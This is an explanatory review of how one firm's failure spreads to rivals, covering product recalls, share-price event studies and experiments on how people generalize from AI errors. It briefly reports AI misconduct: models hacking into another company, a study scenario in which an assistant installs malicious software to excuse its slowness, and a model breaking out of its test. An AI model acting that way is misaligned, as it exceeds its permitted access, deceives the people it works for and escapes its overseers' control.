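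After an E. coli outbreak at Chipotle's Seattle restaurants in 2015, other restaurants' reputations improved, but only if they served Mexican food and were close to a Chipotle. *On the tip of the brain* (Paruchuri, Pollock and Kumar, 2019) found this by comparing restaurants across the region. It attributes the gain to the cause of the outbreak, which it traces to practices that set Chipotle apart from the rest of its industry. The result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the most similar rival always suffers most. However, the finding concerns reputation, not sales, and local circumstances may explain a result from a single outbreak in one city.

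### Drugs

Drugs should be a good test of whether a shared cause produces contagion, because drugs of the same class work in the same way. The best-known case is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in September 2004 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among long-term users. Pfizer sold two painkillers of the same class, Celebrex and Bextra. Doctors had a reason to switch Vioxx patients to Celebrex, because the patients still had joint pain, but also a reason to avoid it, because it might carry the same risks.

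Prescriptions for Celebrex could in principle show which reason mattered more, but only for a short period. In December 2004, less than three months after Vioxx was withdrawn, a separate trial linked high doses of Celebrex itself to heart problems. After that, doctors who stopped prescribing Celebrex were responding to evidence about it as well as to the news about Vioxx, so sales over the following year reflect both reactions. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen make a poor comparison group because many of the patients switched to them.

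Suspicion of the whole class in October 2004 turned out to be justified for Pfizer's Bextra but excessive for its other drug, Celebrex. Pfizer withdrew Bextra in April 2005 at the request of the Food and Drug Administration, which cited heart risks and serious skin reactions. Celebrex stayed on sale with a stronger warning, and a large trial published in 2016 found that moderate doses were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen.

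Much of the older research on drug recalls measured share prices, not prescriptions, so comparisons of sales across industries have to rely mainly on cars, toys and food. Prescriptions would also measure something slightly different from toy sales, because drugs are chosen by doctors, who can read the trial and know which other drugs work the same way, while parents choose toys without such help.

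### Where contagion is strongest

Three conditions might make contagion stronger: rivals could share the cause, buyers can't check quality for themselves, and buyers have few alternatives outside the category. The table compares the first and third with what happened to rivals. The second has no column because it barely varies. Buyers can't see lead in paint, melamine in milk, bacteria in a burrito or software in an engine.

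| Case | Could rivals share the cause? | Alternatives outside the group | Effect on rivals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys, 2007 | Yes: most made toys in China | Books, games, more expensive toys | Sold about 25% fewer toys at Christmas | Freedman and colleagues |
| Volkswagen, 2015 | Possibly, for diesel cars | Japanese and American cars | Lost 34.6% of annual sales, before gains from Volkswagen's customers | Bachmann and colleagues |
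| Chinese dairy, 2008 | Yes: many bought milk from scattered suppliers | Dairy products from other countries | Lost about 54% of export revenue | Bai and colleagues |
| Land O'Lakes, 2003 | Perhaps, for supermarkets' own brands | Margarine and oils | Own brands lost sales; competing brands did not | Mackalski and Belisle |
| Chipotle, 2015 | Mostly not | Other food, or cooking at home | Similar restaurants nearby gained in reputation | Paruchuri and colleagues |

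The best-supported explanation for rivals' losses is a shared cause. Rivals lost heavily where they bought from the same kinds of factory or farm as the company at fault, and gained where the failure came from something specific to that company. But a shared cause is easy to find once we know that sales fell. If the other Mexican restaurants in Seattle had lost customers, someone would have cited the lettuce they all buy as the shared cause.

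Comparisons within a single event are more convincing because the news, the year and the economy are the same for everyone. Among the recalling toymakers' other toys, those similar to the recalled ones lost more sales than dissimilar ones. In the dairy scandal, supply chain structure also affected the spillover, especially where firms bought from many separate suppliers and did not own farms. Both results would be expected if buyers asked, at least roughly, where else the same thing could go wrong.

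There is less evidence about defects that buyers can't see. A parent may notice that a toy has small parts a child could choke on, but can only find lead by testing for it. In 2007, lead replaced choking as the most common reason for toy recalls. Among the recalls with the heaviest news coverage, a company's sales of the recalled type of toy fell by about 35% overall and by about 51% when the hazard was lead. This is consistent with invisible dangers frightening people more, but there were only a handful of these cases, lead is frightening for other reasons too, and the figures cover the recalling company, not its rivals.

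Information about the companies seems to matter even when buyers can't inspect the product. Blameless Chinese dairy firms suffered less damage in countries where people knew more about which firms were involved. New firms suffered more than established ones, presumably because buyers had less of a record to weigh against the news. Most AI labs are young, and few of their customers could say how they differ, so on this evidence they should be more exposed to this kind of damage than Mattel or BMW.

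The third condition appears to have the opposite effect, at least on sales. People who have no substitute can distrust a whole category and keep buying from it. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft, and airlines buy many of the same models, but Borenstein and Zimmerman found little or no effect of plane crashes on demand for air travel, according to Freedman and colleagues. Air travel has no real substitute for crossing an ocean, whereas a foreign supermarket that has lost faith in Chinese milk powder can order it from New Zealand.

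Distrust reduces a category's sales when buyers have close substitutes outside it. Otherwise, distrust is more likely to show up in polls, in demands for regulation, or in customers moving to a rival they don't much trust either.

How much distrust shows up in sales also depends on how broad a group buyers blame. The German carmakers' losses were visible because buyers blamed German makers as a group and could easily switch to Japanese cars. If American drivers had decided in 2015 that every carmaker cheats, most would still have needed a car, and their distrust would hardly have appeared in sales.

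### How long the effects last

Most of these studies are too short to show a lasting effect. The losses after the Land O'Lakes recall disappeared quickly. In Seattle, the gain to Chipotle's neighbours lasted only while the outbreak was on people's minds. Cleeren and colleagues studied the year before and the year after each recall, partly because earlier research had found that the disruption usually settles well within a year.

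The toy losses lasted longer than a few weeks. RC2's first Thomas recall was in June, and parents were still avoiding Thomas vehicles between October and December. But further recalls through the summer and autumn gave parents regular reminders, so they weren't just remembering one scare from six months earlier. The data stop in December 2007, so they don't show whether parents came back the following Christmas.

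Reminders may explain much of why some scandals last longer than others. Paruchuri and colleagues describe research by Piazza and Jourdan on the sexual abuse scandals in the US Catholic Church. Christian denominations with a reputation for stricter standards drew members away from the Church over a long period, during which new cases kept the scandal in the news. But joining a denomination is a bigger commitment than buying a food product, so people who left may have been slower to return for that reason too.

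Supermarkets' own brands gained market share in the year after a national brand recalled a product, and gained more than they did after recalls of own brands. Cleeren and colleagues suggest that some shoppers tried the cheaper product because their usual one was missing from the shelf, and then saw no reason to switch back. If that is right, competitors could keep sales they gained from a recall after the fear has gone. For example, shoppers who found that a supermarket's chocolate tastes the same as Cadbury's could still be buying it after people who had avoided all chocolate returned to their usual brands.

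A quick recovery in sales also doesn't show that anybody fixed the problem. People can forget a hazard that still exists or keep avoiding a product after its hazard is gone. Even a year without an incident is only weak reassurance about a rare failure, as the administrator's arithmetic showed. Buyers who returned to butter within weeks may have been right to do so, but a few weeks without another recall was almost no evidence that it was safe.

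## Rivals' share prices after recalls, and what investors feared

Sales figures take months to collect, but investors can reprice a rival's shares within minutes of bad news. An event study measures how much a share price moved when the news broke, beyond the move expected from the overall stock market. To estimate that expected move, the researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, uses 120 trading days of earlier prices for this, ending ten trading days before the recall in case the news had begun to leak.

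Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A recalls a product and we want to know what this did to its rival, B. In the past, B's shares have moved by about 1.2% whenever the market moved by 1%. On the day of the recall the market rises by 0.5%, so the predicted return on B's shares is 1.2 × 0.5%, or 0.6%. The actual return is −0.9%. The difference is the abnormal return:

−0.9% − 0.6% = −1.5%

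The researcher adds up the abnormal returns for several days around each recall, then averages the totals across many recalls, so unrelated news about particular companies mostly cancels out.

Like a change in sales, the −1.5% is a net figure. Investors may expect B to gain 2% of its value from customers who leave A, lose 1.5% because other buyers give up the product, and lose another 2% because the government will tighten the rules for everyone. Or they may expect B to lose 1.5% because of frightened buyers, with no other effects. B's share price falls by the same amount in both cases. New rules hardly affect sales in the weeks after a recall, but share prices also reflect costs that investors expect years later.

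### Car recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) was the first event study of recalls. According to Stephan's summary, they examined 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981 and found that the recalling company lost an average of 2.48% of its share value over 11 trading days, and that its competitors also lost significantly. They also studied drugs withdrawn between 1974 and 1982. Shares in rival drug companies fell by about 1% in the two weeks around the bad news, according to Cawley and Rizzo's *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* (2005).

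*The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) reports that the carmakers' losses were nearly seven times the direct cost of the recalls. Lawsuits and lost customers could account for some of the difference. *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) gives another possible reason: a recall makes investors expect more recalls from the same company. The hospital administrator reasoned the same way about her supplier. If investors also expect more recalls from other carmakers, those companies' shares should fall too.

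Investors may have partly expected a recall, in which case the fall in the share price understates its cost. Suppose a company is worth R without a recall and R − C with one, and investors think the probability of a recall is p. Before any news, its shares are worth R − pC. When the recall comes, they drop to R − C, a fall of only (1 − p)C. The carmakers had two or three major recalls a year, or about one in every ten two-week periods, so Jarrell and Peltzman set p at 0.1 and treated the fall as 90% of the full cost. The adjustment made little difference to their results.

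A bigger problem was that some of the recalls overlapped. If General Motors announces a recall three days after Ford does, a researcher could easily mistake the damage from GM's own recall for contagion from Ford's. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the study in a paper that borrowed its title, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They corrected the data and kept only the 29 recalls that didn't overlap with any other. The average loss to the recalling company shrank to 0.31%, which could easily be due to chance, and only one recall had a significant effect on the company's shares. The recalls had no significant effect on competitors.

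A study of 29 recalls, though, can miss a fairly large effect. If a carmaker's shares typically stray 5% from their predicted return over 11 days (an assumed figure), the average over 29 recalls would vary by about 0.9% by chance, so a true loss of 1% for rivals might well go unnoticed. The re-examination therefore removes most of the reason to believe that car recalls hurt rivals' shares, but it doesn't show that they have no effect.

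Even the recalling company's loss seems to have been brief. Marcus and Bromiley repeated the analysis with somewhat different data and methods, and found a similar two-day loss that had almost disappeared after ten days. Their 1989 study covered only 91 major recalls that the Wall Street Journal had not hinted at beforehand, and prices rebounded after about a week. Most of the losses fell on Chrysler, which was at risk of bankruptcy in the 1970s, or came in 1977 and 1978, when the US car safety regulator was unusually strict.

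In a later thesis, Stephan examined 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016, each of more than 250,000 cars. The recalling company's shares beat their predicted return in 99 cases and fell short in 102. Stephan suggests that investors now expect recalls and have already allowed for them in the share price. The thesis leaves out Chrysler because its ownership changed so often, so the results don't show whether recalls still hurt the company that had suffered most in the earlier data. It also doesn't cover rivals.

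### Lost buyers or stricter rules

Dangerous drugs provide a better test of why rivals' share prices fall. In the early 1960s, companies withdrew several drugs around the world, including thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The United States tightened its drug-testing requirements in 1962. *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* (Dranove and Olsen, 1994) found that just before the new law, announcements about dangerous side effects lowered share prices across the whole industry, as well as at the companies responsible.

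Sales of other drugs didn't fall, though they should have if investors thought patients and doctors would turn away from drugs in general. Some patients may have stopped taking medicine while others switched to a different drug, but a company that loses one customer and gains another doesn't lose revenue.

Dranove and Olsen then found that shares in European drug makers that did little business in the United States were unaffected. This is strong evidence against a general fear of drugs, because thalidomide did most of its harm in Europe. It is also what we should expect if investors were worried about an American law. Dranove and Olsen also found that in recalls in the 1970s and 1980s, after the law was in place, only the manufacturer of the recalled drug lost share value.

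They concluded that investors had taken the early recalls as a sign that drug testing would soon become more expensive. The first two comparisons support this well, but the third is weaker because Jarrell and Peltzman found losses for rival drug companies during some of the same years. By contrast, Cawley and Rizzo cite a study by Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda of drug withdrawals between 1966 and 1998, which found that competitors' shares had risen significantly five days after the announcement.

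The timing of the losses also helps separate the two explanations. In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. The government then required stricter packaging for medicines sold without a prescription. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992), in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, found that Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson, lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. Twenty-eight other drug companies lost an average of $310 million each, but these losses came around the dates of the packaging proceedings rather than the poisonings.

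The timing is hard to explain if investors mainly feared losing customers, because customers had most reason to panic in the first few days. The size of the loss is more doubtful. The estimate for the 28 companies together is about $8.7 billion, nearly four times what Johnson & Johnson lost, and it's hard to see how seals and new packaging could cost that much. Investors may have expected more rules, or the estimate may include the effect of other bad news for drug companies in those weeks.

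In the Tylenol study, rivals' shares rose relative to those of Johnson & Johnson, which lost 29% of its value. Cawley and Rizzo count this as evidence that rivals benefited, but rivals' shares could also have fallen, just by less.

Cawley and Rizzo studied patients, using a national survey of Americans' medical care from 1996 to 2002. During those years, companies withdrew seven drugs from six classes, including the two in the diet-pill combination fen-phen. After a withdrawal, some patients also quit the remaining drugs in the class, which is contagion, but overall the number of people using those drugs rose. Results varied between classes, and there was no comparable class of drugs to show what would have happened without a withdrawal. Still, if rivals usually gain patients, a fall in their share prices probably has some cause other than lost patients.

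The same seems to be true where customers can't or won't leave. Cawley and Rizzo mention two studies in which airlines' shares fell after a competitor's crash and nuclear power companies' shares fell after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But Borenstein and Zimmerman found that crashes have little or no effect on demand for air travel, and few households in 1979 could choose who generated their electricity. Nuclear investors were presumably more worried about inspections, repairs and delays to new plants than about losing customers, and airline investors more worried about insurance.

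Public distrust matters even when regulation is what hurts the rivals, because legislators often act in response to voters' alarm. Someone who keeps taking her medicine but writes to her senator about drug safety doesn't reduce the industry's sales, but she may still add to its costs for decades.

### Which rivals gain

After a failure, investors often mark down most companies in an industry and bid up a few. *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, describes Naumovska and Lavie's study of 242 listed American software companies between 1991 and 2001. In that period, the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against 16 companies for misrepresenting their finances. Over three days, the accused companies lost about 31% of their value on average, and the others lost about 2%.

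Naumovska and Lavie modelled contagion, which they call stigma, together with the competitive effect. They measured similarity by sorting the companies' products into 464 functions and scoring the overlap between each pair of companies from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.26. Losses grew with overlap up to 0.59, where a company lost about half a percentage point more than one with average overlap. Beyond that the losses shrank, and above about 0.9 they turned into gains. Only five or six of an accused company's 76 or so rivals had an overlap that high.

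This helps explain why similar rivals usually suffered, but sometimes gained, in the experiments and sales data. A company that makes roughly the same kind of software attracts suspicion, but it isn't a good replacement the way a company with almost exactly the same product would be. The turning point is uncertain because it depends on a handful of very close rivals in each of only 16 cases.

Naumovska and Lavie think the losses come largely from less expert investors who assume guilt by association. Consistent with this, hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in the closest rivals after an accusation, while banks and insurers did not. That shows the experts could spot the likely winners, but it doesn't show that everyone else was wrong to sell the losers. Software companies may well have used similar accounting practices, and one enforcement action may lead to others. *Financial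 Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* found that accusations of fraud did more harm to opaque rivals, where a careful investor would worry most about hidden problems. It also found that rivals lost value in competitive industries and gained in less competitive ones, much as Lang and Stulz had found for bankruptcies.

A company's rivals can also lose value when the company has done nothing wrong and nobody expects a new law. Kleine, Friederich and Paul (2024), in *Celebrity Endorser Scandals and Competitor Firm Value*, studied 121 scandals between 1981 and 2015 involving celebrities who advertised for listed companies. Over eight days, the sponsors lost 1.13% of their value and their direct competitors lost 0.37%, even though the study excluded competitors that sponsored the same celebrity. Investors interviewed for the study said they seldom looked into how such minor news would affect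 each competitor.

On average, competitors lost 0.71% in industries where the companies were much alike and nothing in other industries. Kleine and colleagues take this as support for the accessibility-diagnosticity framework, in which similarity helps a scandal to spread. But they measured similarity by how closely an industry's share prices usually move together. If bad news about the whole industry arrived in the same week as a scandal, the sponsor and its competitors would fall together, most of all in these industries. The researchers excluded companies with important news of their own, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The effect was also far from universal, as 263 of the 594 competitor results were positive.

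Whether rivals' shares rise or fall on average depends a great deal on which events researchers choose. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 recalls announced by US agencies from 1990 to 2014 and finds that rivals' shares rose slightly in the short term. Most recalls are small, specific to one product, and don't lead to changes in the law, so we can learn little about a disaster like thalidomide from an average over all of them.

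### Share prices and AI

An event study of an AI incident would be harder to do well than one of a car recall, because several leading labs are private or were until recently. A newly listed lab has no record of how its share price normally moves with the market, and Stephan's method would require about six months of trading before a researcher could include it.

Other labs belong to large companies that earn most of their money elsewhere. Suppose AI models make up 10% of such a company's value, and an incident at a rival lowers that part's value by 5%. The company's shares would fall by 0.5%, less than they move on many ordinary days. Kleine and colleagues could detect an average loss of 0.37% because they had hundreds of observations. Far fewer AI incidents have been serious enough to move share prices, and they differ more from one another than celebrity scandals do.

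AI news also comes in clusters. In the same week as an incident, one lab may release a new model, another may report its earnings, and a legislator may propose a bill. If researchers kept only the cases without other news, as Hoffer and colleagues did, they might have almost none left, but keeping the rest would risk repeating the mistake that Hoffer and colleagues found. Investors who already expect frequent incidents will also react less to each one. If they think there is a 50% chance of a serious failure in a given period, share prices will fall by only half its cost when it happens.

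The drug studies suggest better comparisons. If investors fear a new American law, an incident should hurt AI companies that sell mainly in the United States more than similar companies that sell mainly elsewhere, as happened with drug makers in the early 1960s. Their shares should also fall when the bill advances, even if they hardly moved on the day of the incident. If investors fear lost customers, shares should fall straight away, and the rivals' user numbers should later show whether investors were right.

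These tests would work less well if the new rules helped some of the companies they applied to. A large lab can afford auditors and lawyers that a small one can't, so investors might expect strict regulation to remove some of the large lab's competition. Its shares could then rise after another lab's failure for reasons unrelated to public trust.

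## Experiments on how people generalize from AI failures

Researchers can control what news people see in an experiment, but not in the stock market. Several teams have used this control to test whether people who learn that one AI system has failed expect other AI systems to fail too. Some also show part of the sample the same story with a human in place of the AI, because people generalize from human failures as well.

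### Algorithmic transference

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. In the basic design, half the participants read about an algorithm that made mistakes in a government job, such as calculating benefits. The other half read the same story about a person. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make mistakes in the same job elsewhere.

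One study adapted a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-provided home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. In one version an algorithm made the cut, and in the other a person did. The 205 participants then rated how likely an algorithm or a person working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

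That gap is modest, about a third of a standard deviation. If you picked one participant from each group at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating roughly 60% of the time. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative US sample (4.81 versus 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 versus 4.78).

The main weakness of the design is that nobody rated the second algorithm or person without first reading about a failure. Suppose people would have rated Kentucky's algorithm at 5.0 and its employee at 4.3 before hearing any news. Then the story would have raised the algorithm's rating by about 0.3 points and the employee's by about 0.5, meaning people generalized more from the human failure. In some of the studies, everyone read that between 35% and 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, which should have brought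 expectations closer together. But participants could still have thought that algorithms do worse than average.

A study of 403 people provides some evidence against the objection that participants simply disliked algorithms. Some of them also read that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the rating of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. If participants had simply disliked algorithms, the gap should have remained, so some of it probably came from generalizing from one algorithm to another.

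It is less clear how much of the pessimism about the second algorithm came from its perceived similarity to the first. In a separate check with 200 people, the same text cut the perceived similarity of the algorithms from 5.34 to 2.63 out of 7. Yet the text lowered the rating by only 0.64 points. Most of the pessimism must have had another cause, such as the statement that more than a third of calculations are wrong.

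Longoni and colleagues also asked parents how likely they were to apply for family benefits from an agency. Parents who had read about a faulty algorithm were less inclined to apply to an agency that used an algorithm than parents who had read about a faulty employee were to apply to one that used a person (3.97 against 2.93, where 7 meant "unlikely to apply"). In another study, participants read about a failure in a police department's work to prevent child abuse. They trusted a second police department much less if it used an algorithm for this work than if it used a person (2.52 against 4.02). But many people would presumably object to a police algorithm for detecting child abuse even if they hadn't read about a faulty one.

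### Why AI systems seem alike

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as alike. In one study, 502 participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people doing the same job (5.60 versus 4.46). This difference in perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap between the two predictions of failure. Knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question quiz, made no difference.

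But participants answered the questions about similarity after predicting whether the second algorithm would fail, so some may have answered in a way that justified their prediction. The experiment with the different contractors is better evidence that perceived similarity matters, because the researchers changed it themselves in that experiment.

There is less reason to think that people see algorithms as alike because AI is an outgroup. The researchers asked 300 people how far various algorithms and workers belonged to the same group as they did. Algorithms scored 1.86 and workers 5.34, but it's unsurprising that people don't see algorithms as part of their own group. They may see algorithms as alike for the same reason they see pocket calculators as alike, which is that most calculators work the same way.

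*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation, that people think AI can't learn from its mistakes. It reports four experiments in which people generalized more from AI errors than from comparable human errors. This belief alone explains why someone would expect the same system to fail again. For her to expect a different system to fail, she would also have to think that both had the same fault to begin with.

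The gap appeared only among people who were fairly uncomfortable with new technology, scoring above about 3.2 on a five-point scale. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision using the second algorithm's calculations. Participants rated that combination 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm alone and 4.60 for a person alone. They may still have generalized just as much, but assumed that the person would catch the mistakes.

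Either way, it would help the hospital administrator's supplier, whose system drafts letters for a person to check, but it would be less help to a lab that markets its agents as working without supervision.

A rival lab might also try the other remedy and tell people that its systems are different from the one that failed. Participants in the experiment read this as a plain statement of fact, but it would sound much more self-serving coming from a competitor just after the failure. Like any denial, it could also backfire with customers who hadn't suspected the lab.

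### AI that misbehaves

The algorithms in those experiments made mistakes, but some AI incidents look more like misconduct, as when OpenAI's models hacked into another company. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether one AI's misconduct affects people's moral judgments of other AIs.

Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which got its coworkers into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. By comparing the two versions, the researchers could measure how much the misconduct itself changed opinions of the assistant's group, which Longoni and colleagues could not do with their design.

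In the first study, 720 participants answered questions about chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. Misconduct by one assistant made people think the others were more likely to act immorally, less likely to act morally, and less deserving of moral concern. After the researchers set aside the effect of whether the group was human, the misconduct accounted for about 13% of the variation in how likely people thought the group was to act immorally, 6% in how likely they thought it was to act morally, and 2% in how much moral concern they thought it deserved.

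There was no clear difference between chatbots and humans on any of the three attitudes. Apparently people generalize from one human personal assistant to others in the profession about as readily as from one chatbot to other chatbots.

In the second study, with 684 participants, the assistant was called Ezal and the questions were about "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". The table shows participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely each group was to act immorally.

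| Group | After the harmless act | After the misconduct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

When Ezal was an AI, misconduct raised Ezal's own rating by 2.79 points, and about two-fifths of that change carried over to AIs in general. When Ezal was human, almost none carried over to humans in general. The moral concern people thought AIs deserved also fell, from 4.28 to 3.65, while the fall for humans, from 6.59 to 6.34, was not statistically significant. The result for acting morally is less certain, because Manoli and colleagues report a highly significant drop for AIs, but their averages differ by only 0.22 points, which looks too small to be highly significant.

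The study can't show that giving the assistant a name protected other humans but not other AIs, because the researchers changed three things at once. They named the assistant, widened the group from assistants to all humans or all AIs, and had every participant rate both groups. Widening the group seems enough to explain the result for humans, since one personal assistant's dishonesty may be weak evidence about other personal assistants but is almost no evidence about humanity.

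The term "double standard" also needs some care, because although participants changed their minds more about AIs than about humans, even after the misconduct they thought AIs less likely to act immorally (3.61) than humans (4.15). They may have changed their minds less about humans because they already had a fairly low opinion of them, based on a lifetime of evidence, while they knew much less about AIs. If so, the gap in how much people change their minds might shrink as they get more experience of AI, but if it comes from AI being an outgroup, it should last.

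### From one system or task to the next

Participants in these studies only read about AI, whereas Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, designed an experiment in which people use several algorithms for different tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues, people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. They attribute this to the bad experience lowering people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. If so, a failure could put people off AI without making them think any particular rival is worse.

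In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the simulated AI was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about images. Participants did ten rounds of each task and saw the correct answer after every round, so they had many chances to notice the difference.

To calculate how much each answer should have changed a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy, the researchers treated her starting belief as if it came from watching earlier rounds. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had seen six successes and four failures. One more failure would make six successes in eleven rounds, or about 55%, so her estimate should fall by between five and six points. The researchers inferred how sure she was from her own forecast of how one right or wrong answer would change her estimate.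 Participants moved only half as far as they should have by this calculation, so they changed their minds less than their own forecasts implied.

Participants carried their impression of the AI into the next task. Once the researchers accounted for this impression, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task had no further effect. People who have had similar experiences with an AI system may therefore draw different conclusions about what else it can do.

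*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't. This suggests how a failure at one kind of work could damage an AI's reputation for another. But the finding concerns a single system, and a user who thinks her chatbot is bad at everything still has good reason to try a different one.

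### Failures that look stupid

AI can succeed at tasks people find hard and still fail at ones they find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people take these failures as a sign of low ability. They used 414 school math problems, on which an early version of ChatGPT scored 82% and people scored 67%. The problems people found difficult were no harder for ChatGPT than the rest.

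In the experiment, 911 participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve one problem, found out how it had done on another, and then revised their prediction. A failure lowered their estimate more if the failed problem was easy for people. This would have been sensible for judging a person, but how easy people found a problem did not predict how ChatGPT would do on it.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of its real mistakes. The answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. For instance, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than advice on baby food.

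The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the understandable ones. Fewer also went on to use Dewey (1.3% against 3.3%), though these percentages represent only about six and fifteen people.

So the public may react more strongly to an AI incident that looks absurd than to one that experts find more worrying. A chatbot's failure to count the letters in a word makes a better headline than a subtle flaw in how it handles medical records.

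A more recent experiment casts some doubt on this. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool trying to draw ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complicated diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, and earned 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. They bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complicated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

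These participants saw ten results and then a summary, so they could probably tell which diagrams the tool was bad at. Dewey's users had no such pattern to learn from. Strange failures may put people off mainly when they can't predict what will go wrong next, as Anthis and colleagues suggest.

The number of errors also had surprisingly little effect on the bids. Someone who expected the tool to keep working as often as it had in the demonstration would value a turn at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, but average bids fell only from 27 cents to 21. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing this well could explain why the bids started so low, but not why they fell so little.

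### When people tolerate AI errors

People may also keep trusting an AI because they don't notice that it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

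Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

Someone who uses a chatbot every day may have encountered dozens of its mistakes without noticing them. When an AI failure makes the news, however, the report tells them that the AI was wrong. That incident could be one of the few failures they ever learn about, and so influence them more than its share of all failures would justify. This might also help explain how the public can trust AI too much in everyday use and still react sharply to an incident.

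Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, found that people judged AI more harshly than humans for the same failures. They asked 541 Americans about a fatal brain operation or a lost lawsuit, with either a human or an AI as the surgeon or jury. Participants rated the AI's decisions 2.28 out of 5 for fairness, against 2.72 for the humans' decisions. They expected AI to perform consistently, which made them harsher when it failed, but they also thought it had less control over the outcome, which made them more lenient.

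In an experiment with 8,000 people in Canada, Coloumbe (*Public Opinion on Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*) found that participants reacted strongly against AI errors in public services, whether the errors were false positives or false negatives. Jones-Jang and Park also found that people dislike AI errors. But Coloumbe's experiment measured reactions to the service where the error happened, so it doesn't show whether distrust spreads to other AI systems.

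People sometimes blame a human instead of the AI. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 219 participants judged a technician who worked with AI support. They trusted the technician less after a failure, but their trust in the AI didn't fall detectably. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small drop. If the result holds up, an incident should do less damage to other AI companies when a person was visibly in charge than when an AI acted alone.

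### Rival labs

None of these experiments shows that distrust spreads from one lab's brand to another's. No published experiment appears to have measured what people thought of a named lab's rivals after hearing about a failure at that lab.

The closest experiment is an additional study by Longoni and colleagues, in which 299 people read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. They then rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to make the same mistake. The average rating was 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands.

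A failure seems to spread less between brands than between algorithms, but this may not protect rival AI labs. Participants thought that people had made the brand's decisions (5.97 on a scale where 7 meant "made by people"), whereas the public may well blame a lab's failures on an algorithm. Whether people treat its rivals more like other brands or more like other algorithms could depend on how the news describes the incident. "The model broke out of its test" draws attention to AI, while "managers ignored a warning" draws attention to that company.

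Advice to companies goes beyond this evidence. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) lists five consumer attitudes that companies should prepare for, including a loss of trust in other AI systems. *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI* (Wang and Laufer, 2026) uses real cases to illustrate five kinds of crisis that can spread from one organization to others. Real cases can show how a crisis might spread, but not what people would have thought of the other organizations without the crisis.

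The experiments also tend to leave out the competitive effect. A lab's customers can usually switch to a rival, so one lab's failure can help another. But a benefits claimant can't move to a state with a better algorithm, and Manoli and colleagues' participants weren't choosing an assistant, so in these settings a failure can only harm other AI systems or leave them unaffected.

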